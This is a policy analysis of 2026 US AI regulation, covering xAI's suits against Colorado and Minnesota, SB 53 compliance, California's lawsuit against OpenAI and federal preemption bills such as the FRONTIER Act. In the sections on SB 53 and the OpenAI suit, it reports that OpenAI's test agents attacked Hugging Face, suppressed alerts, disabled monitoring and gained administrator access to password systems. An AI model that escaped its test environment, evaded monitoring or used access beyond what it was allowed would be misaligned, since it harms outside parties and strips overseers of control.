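Long before anyone sued over the Colorado AI Act, the officials responsible for it, Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, warned that a patchwork of state rules would make it harder to build a strong technology sector. Legislators tried to amend the act but could only agree to delay it, eventually to June 30, 2026, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

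Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to redesign or retrain its chatbot, Grok, to express Colorado's views about fairness. It also made two arguments under the dormant Commerce Clause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). First, it argued that the law controlled business outside Colorado because it applied to any system that affected even one Coloradan. Second, it argued that companies might have to retrain their models for the whole country, a burden it considered clearly excessive compared with the law's benefits.

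The Justice Department moved to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on April 24. It had never before intervened in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, and Colorado's was the only one Trump's executive order had singled out.

The department relied only on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It argued that companies could avoid liability for unequal results only by treating people differently by race or sex, and it objected that the law exempted systems meant to increase diversity. Neither argument has an obvious use against SB 53, which doesn't regulate discrimination. The department left the Commerce Clause out of its complaint, although the executive order had told its lawyers to use it against state AI laws. A ruling on xAI's Commerce Clause argument would have been much more useful for predicting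 what will happen to the frontier laws.

The court did not rule on whether to block Colorado's AI act. Before the act took effect, Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed not to enforce it against xAI until the court ruled, and xAI agreed not to seek a ruling until Weiser had finished writing regulations. Governor Jared Polis signed the act's replacement on May 14.

The lawsuit probably hastened a change that Governor Polis already wanted. He signed the revision 20 days after the Justice Department's motion, but the state had been trying to revise the act since 2024, and the June deadline was getting close. Without the suit, legislators might have postponed the law again.

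The worry about the technology sector was partly about where companies would choose to do business, so fear of relocation may also have contributed. In Colorado, this fear was a general concern about the state's reputation, which is harder to test than a particular company's threat to leave.

### An appeals court blocks Minnesota's ban

Minnesota banned an AI product, which none of the frontier laws does. HF 1606 forbids companies from letting people use their websites, apps or software to turn a real person's picture into a nude or sexual image. The state Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it with one vote against, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026. Companies can face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

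The law was due to take effect on August 1. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment, and two days later asked for an emergency order to block it. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that Judge Donovan Frank refused the emergency order on July 31 and a longer-lasting injunction on September 4. His main reason was that the company had waited almost three months after the law was signed to sue. He also found that xAI would not suffer irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favored the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim.

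xAI appealed the same day. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended the law while the appeal continues, so the ban had been in force for only two months.

The appeals court's one-sentence order gave no reasons. Judges who are deciding whether to suspend a law usually consider how likely the challenger is to win, so the order is a bad sign for Minnesota. But the judges might object to any ban of this kind, or only to how far this one goes. Constantin (2026) explains in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a platform can be liable even if it didn't know or intend that a user would create a nudified image. According to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*, xAI says that Grok already has "rigorous protections" against these images. Under this rule, xAI could still be punished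 if a user got around them.

In August, the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warning that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. The department took no side on the injunction.

Almost every legislator in Minnesota supported the ban, which made repeal very unlikely but did not protect the ban in court. xAI had no important operations in the state that it could threaten to move, so a lawsuit was more useful to the company. The case has limited bearing on the frontier laws because Minnesota restricts what images people can make, while SB 53 requires companies to publish information about their own safety practices.

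A closer test is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal trial court refused to block the law, and in April 2026 the case was before the Ninth Circuit. A win for the state would help it defend the more factual parts of SB 53, but would help less with risk assessments, which involve more disputed judgments.

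### Whether developers obey SB 53

Only California has a record of compliance so far. The leading developers have published safety frameworks, as they did before SB 53 required them to, and Anthropic released a separate framework specifically for that law in December 2025.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with advanced hacking abilities. It was the first prominent accusation that a developer had not followed its own framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded the wording was ambiguous.

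California has announced no penalty over the release. Whoever was right, the dispute shows a weakness in the law. Companies write their own frameworks, so a company that writes a vague one gives itself a defense.

Incident reports are harder to check because SB 53 keeps them out of the public record. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries every year, starting in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports developers have filed, or whether OpenAI filed one about the Hugging Face attack.

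OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. While the bill awaited Newsom's signature, Wiener's office gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents that companies would report. The enacted definition is narrower. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and nobody has alleged that the attack hurt anyone. They must also report catastrophic harm, but the attack did not cause harm on that scale.

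The one category that requires no actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer. Breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception, so this category may not cover the attack either. It comes closer to covering what OpenAI reported in October 2026, that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state would still have to show that the agents used deception outside a test designed to provoke it, and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

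### California sues OpenAI under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had prepared to enforce the state's new AI laws. In late 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed OpenAI. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) names two new laws on children's chatbots and toys that the office was ready to enforce once they took effect, but it doesn't mention SB 53.

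On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

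The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the count is OpenAI's own and that not all of the incidents were attacks on other companies.

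Bonta accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices as well as unfair or fraudulent ones, so the state may be able to use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim under that law.

Some of the allegations sound like violations of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and gave the public false assurances. But Bonta would have had to win arguments on two points, because an internal policy may not be part of the published framework, and a hack of one company is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

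The older laws also let him ask for more than the fines that SB 53 provides for. This suit seeks court orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines under the older laws are smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total only $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted a violation for each person OpenAI misled.

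The state used a subpoena to investigate these incidents, and the complaint says OpenAI responded mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted documents. SB 53's reporting rules should have made the subpoena less necessary. If they covered every serious loss of control, even when no one was hurt, officials would have had a right to hear about such incidents within 15 days.

OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The company's spokesman promised to keep working "constructively" with Bonta's office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

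California sued OpenAI despite having a lot to lose, which suggests that fear of relocation does not control its enforcement. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). About half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

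This is an imperfect test, because the attack was so widely known that doing nothing would also have been politically damaging. Bonta might be more cautious about a missed deadline or a vague safety framework that few voters had heard of. Still, he took OpenAI to court a year after settling with it over its corporate structure, despite its importance to the state's economy.

The table lists the pressure that best explains what happened to each bill, although several of these explanations are uncertain.

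| Bill | Main pressure | What changed | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Industry objections to its duties; warnings that companies would leave | Newsom vetoed it | Dead |
| California SB 53 | The earlier veto; industry objections | No shutdown duty, audits or new liability | In force; no known fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Calls to match California; possibly the executive order | Lost its ban on dangerous models; penalties cut by 90% | Starts January 2027 |
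| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear | Added yearly audits, delayed until 2028 | Signed; starts January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Unclear | Final changes unclear | Probably signed by October 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | White House letter | Died in the state Senate | Dead; could return in 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Officials' own doubts; lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department | Replaced by a law based mainly on notices | Replacement signed in May 2026 |
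| Minnesota HF 1606 | Lawsuit by xAI | None to the text | Suspended during the appeal |
| Connecticut SB 5 | CCIA's request for a veto | The governor signed it anyway | Enacted |

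## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

A White House letter helped stop Utah's bill and a federal lawsuit hastened Colorado's rewrite, but neither changed federal law. President Trump and his allies in Congress have also tried to override state AI laws nationwide. So far they have produced two failed attempts at legislation, an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these displaces SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The FRONTIER Act, still before the House, would displace most of the duties in all three, although one of its two sponsors is now rewriting it so that stricter state rules survive.

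### The ten-year moratorium

The first and broadest attempt came in 2025, when House Republicans added a clause to Trump's tax and spending bill that barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The clause put no federal safety rules in place of those laws. Under the clause, California could still have passed SB 53 that September, but it could not have enforced the law until 2035.

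The budget process that let Senate Republicans pass the bill without 60 votes allows only provisions about spending and revenue, so they tied the clause to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet networks. States could have kept their AI laws under this version, but Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) explains that those that heavily regulated AI companies could not have used an extra $500 million for AI development. Democrats argued that the wording would also let the Commerce Department take back money from the original fund.

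On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium clause. The vote shows how little support there was for stopping state regulation without replacing it. It is weaker evidence about a bill that sets federal standards, because a senator could easily reject the moratorium and accept such a bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the main objection to the moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing", according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026).

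Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed this. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were looking for another way to pass it. Trump signed his executive order nine days later.

### What the executive order achieved

Executive Order 14365 could not override state laws by itself, so it relied mainly on the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission.

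The Justice Department had to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The department's best-known case was over Colorado's AI Act, which the state replaced before the court had ruled.

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force to challenge. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, that work and the Federal Communications Commission's work on a disclosure standard were still stalled in May. Broadband Breakfast's late November review of the year's federal moves did not mention a published list, so the department may never have finished one.

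The order also made states with onerous laws ineligible for broadband money left over after they had paid for their networks. Broadband Breakfast put the total at $21 billion, or about $375 million on average for each of the 56 states and territories in the program. A governor might well give up a minor AI law for that much. But Congress normally has to state the conditions on federal grants clearly, so a state that lost money would have a good argument that the administration, not Congress, had set this one. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

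There is no clear evidence that any state has lost broadband money over an AI law. In late November, Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) still described the funding condition as something the president had said he would impose.

Republican officials objected to the order too. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis argued that "an executive order can't block states" and promised to keep regulating AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

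In November 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had merged the litigation task force into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force. Attorney General Todd Blanche had created the larger task force in an October 13 memorandum, and ExecutiveGov reports that it takes over the old group's open cases and staff. The new task force's main purpose is to coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters that misuse advanced AI. According to the National Law Review, the old task force's work is only part of one of the six functions listed in the memorandum.

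The merger probably makes lawsuits against states a lower priority, since the same officials now have other work. But the new body also coordinates the department's own civil lawsuits over AI, so it could still challenge SB 53.

### The White House framework

In a four-page framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The framework has no legal force, but it shows what legislation the president might sign.

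It describes AI development as inherently interstate and asks Congress to stop states from regulating it. That would remove most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States also could not penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States would keep their general laws, including child and consumer protections, and their rules on the government's own use of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).

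Under the framework, states would also keep their zoning laws, including the power to decide where companies put data centers. The framework would therefore preserve rules that a company can avoid by building in another state, while overriding disclosure laws that would still apply if the company moved.

Developers might have faced few new federal duties in return. Lennett (2026) explains in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that the framework opposes a new federal body to regulate AI and prefers existing agencies and industry standards. Alan Butler's group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

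The framework could also affect Republican states. Texas has a bipartisan law that forbids developing AI that encourages people to kill themselves. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, told the Associated Press that a federal statute based on the framework could remove parts of the Texas law and leave others in force (AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026)).

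Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, drafted her own bill, which would have preempted state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The FTC's proposed statement

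The FTC bases its argument for overriding state AI laws on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under this argument, a state law that makes a company alter a model's truthful answers might force the company to deceive its customers, which would conflict with the federal ban. On July 1, 2026, the Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that applied this reasoning to laws like Colorado's AI Act, which the state had already replaced.

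A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, but courts don't have to agree with it. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would barely affect the three frontier laws, because none of them dictates a model's answers, and a duty such as reporting a stolen model within 72 hours doesn't require a developer to deceive customers.

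### The June draft and its three-year freeze

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal safety rules in exchange for some of the states' power. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, had motivated her to join him.

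*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States would have kept their general laws and their power to regulate models at or after deployment. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. The federal transparency and audit rules would have expired along with the preemption unless Congress renewed them.

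Reports disagreed about how the draft federal bill would affect the three state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* claimed that the draft would not override SB 315 and similar laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. The second account is more convincing because it comes from a sponsor's office and because a duty to manage the risks of training a model plainly regulates development. Still, a state could have argued that its transparency reporting requirement survived, since companies publish those reports when they release a model.

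DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23. Section 9 covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption has no end date. States could not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports.

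The bill doesn't define "new", and whether the existing laws survive could depend on what it means. If it means any duty that a state adds to the federal ones, SB 53 loses most of its force. If it means only duties that states create after Congress acts, all three laws survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the first reading, because it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. But the summary would not be part of the statute, and some judges give such documents little weight.

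The table shows the likely result under each proposal, based on the sponsors' reading of the July bill. The last column assumes Trahan's rewrite keeps that bill's federal duties, because she has released only an outline.

| State duty | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (all three states) | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Survives only where stricter |
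| Publish a report on each new model (all three) | Disputed | Displaced | Survives only where stricter |
| Report incidents (all three) | Probably displaced, at least before release | Displaced | California's 15 days gives way to 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit (Illinois) | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Adds little to the federal yearly audit |
| Ownership statement (New York, Illinois) | Unclear | Unclear | Adds little to the federal yearly statement |
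| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | Probably survives | Probably survives | Survives |

Whistleblower protection probably survives the July bill because Section 9 covers disclosures by a developer, not by its employees. This matters because the bill gives whistleblowers no channel of their own, as ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* points out. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

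California's suit against OpenAI could also continue, because the bill preserves general laws such as those on public nuisance and unfair competition. The state would, however, have more trouble using a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim.

Section 9 does not expressly stop a state from banning a dangerous model. The three areas it covers are disclosure, auditing and reporting, and a simple ban on releasing models above a certain level of risk, like the one in New York's original RAISE Act, falls under none of them. A developer would argue that a state ban conflicts with the federal system as a whole, and a court might agree. It would be odd for Congress to stop California from requiring a safety report but let it prohibit the model.

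### What developers would owe instead

The July bill's federal duties are stricter than the state ones in several ways. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. That requirement would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53's narrower definition may not have covered. Large developers would need a yearly audit, and the largest would also need a licensed outside body to assess whether their safety measures were adequate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no official has under the three state laws.

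The bill would also cover some companies that are now exempt from the states' heaviest duties. A developer would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years. A well-funded startup could meet that test with annual revenue far below the states' $500 million threshold.

Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued. State attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports and sue under the federal act. But if the US attorney general sued first, no state could sue the same company over the same violations while that case was open. A federal suit filed after a state's would pause the state's case. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file a weak case and keep California from pursuing its own for years.

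Some people who worry about AI safety support the bill because of these duties, despite its preemption clause. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, objected to the June draft but backed the new version after the sponsors narrowed its preemption to catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

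Section 9 has no delayed start, so state duties could end on the day the president signed the act. Developers, however, would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor, and the government would have 180 days to set up an incident reporting system. Vermont's food labels similarly disappeared years before companies had to comply with the federal rule that replaced them.

The ban on state incident reporting would also cover developers of any AI model, while only frontier developers would have to report to the federal government. California, for example, could not require incident reports from a company whose model took 10^25 operations to train, and no federal rule would require them either. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the gap could grow if smaller models became more dangerous.

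### Trahan's floor

On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan released the outline that would turn Section 9 into a floor. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

A federal floor would matter most for future state laws, because the federal reporting deadline and yearly audit would match or exceed the requirements in existing ones. If Illinois later required audits every three months, a floor would allow it, but the July bill would not.

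Congress would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single duties. SB 53 has a longer deadline than the July bill but protects whistleblowers. If a court compared them as a whole and found SB 53 weaker, California could lose its whistleblower protection too. Comparing each duty separately would avoid that, but companies would then have to follow a mix of state and federal rules, which they want preemption to end.

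### The case against fifty rulebooks

Technology companies argue that different rules in every state would waste money and slow their work. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, gives the example of online safety laws that require a company to check users' ages but restrict the personal data it needs to do so (Keith). The difficulty is real, but Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would not solve it, because the bill leaves age verification and the protection of minors to the states.

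The frontier laws are a weaker example of a patchwork because only three states have them and their texts are very similar. The patchwork argument would be stronger if ten more states passed laws with different definitions and audit methods.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, which he expects because companies would adopt AI faster without state rules. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

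More than 90% of the estimate therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption. If the faster adoption from preemption produced only half the extra revenue, the total would fall to about $320 billion. If state laws had almost no effect on adoption, only about $39 billion would remain. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it can't show what Congress would gain by overriding SB 53. How quickly a developer must report an incident to California, for example, is unlikely to affect whether a hospital uses its chatbot.

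Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law, so judging the patchwork of state laws by the number of bills makes it seem far worse than it is.

A better argument for federal rules is that catastrophic risks cross state lines, as Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. This is a strong reason for a federal minimum but not for a federal maximum, because a state that requires more audits doesn't harm its neighbors.

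Delay makes preemption harder. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). As more states pass laws, more members of Congress have a home-state law to defend. Companies also have more reason to want preemption, so their lobbying is likely to grow.

### States that say they would rather wait for Congress

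Many state legislators defend their laws as a response to federal inaction. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told NPR that she likes the idea of a strong federal law, but that "until that exists" states must keep the ability to pass their own (NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026)). This argument is persuasive against the moratorium, which offered no federal rules, but it would be much weaker once Congress passed a serious safety law.

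The governors' position also protects frontier safety laws less than it first appears to. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, formed a bipartisan group of governors this fall, saying they "cannot just sit on our hands" while Washington did nothing (CBS News, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). On November 22 the group published principles meant to guide the incoming Congress (National Governors Association, *Governors Call for AI Action*, 2026).

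According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the governors want the federal government to handle national and international risks and states to protect consumers, workers and children. SB 53 is about national risks. Under this division, Congress could take over catastrophic risk and leave states their rules on chatbots, hiring and fraud, which is close to what the July bill does. The governors warned against federal overreach, so they might still object to a ceiling, but they have not claimed catastrophic risk as a subject for the states.

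Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill on safety plans and incident reports the White House opposed, also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still plans to bring the bill back next year, which is consistent with that view as long as Congress has passed nothing.

He mainly objects to a long freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate on December 1. The summer's events support him. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about five weeks after Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, and the attack exposed a gap in SB 53's definition of an incident. If a similar gap appeared in a federal law during a freeze, states could not fill it.

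Supporters can answer that a federal agency would keep the rules current, since the July bill requires a yearly review of the rules for safety frameworks. But an agency can neglect its reviews, especially under a president who dislikes regulation, and the bill's limits on the states would last until Congress repealed them. Fiefia's objection therefore applies more strongly to the July bill than to the three-year freeze he criticized.

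Butler, of EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally. Federal law would override a state rule only where the two directly conflicted. Companies would get more consistency without states losing protections. But a state could still add duties later, so Schruers would not get the single standard he wants.

### The votes in Congress

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. That should be enough to pass Trahan's version in the House. In the Senate they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

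The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trump is therefore unlikely to welcome a bill that adds federal duties and lets California go further. But he can't get the preemption he wants without Democratic votes. Unless one side accepts much of the other's bill, the state laws will stay in force.

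Republicans control Congress until January, and Obernolte said on November 22 that it could still pass a bill this year. As of September, the FRONTIER Act had made no progress since its referral to committee in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Congress could add a preemption clause to the year-end defense bill, as Republicans tried to do in 2025, but the reported negotiations over AI in this year's bill concern chip exports to China. News reports up to early December mention no further vote on preemption.

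At the December debate, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect one. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. If Congress adjourns without passing the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire, and Trahan will have to introduce her version as a new bill.
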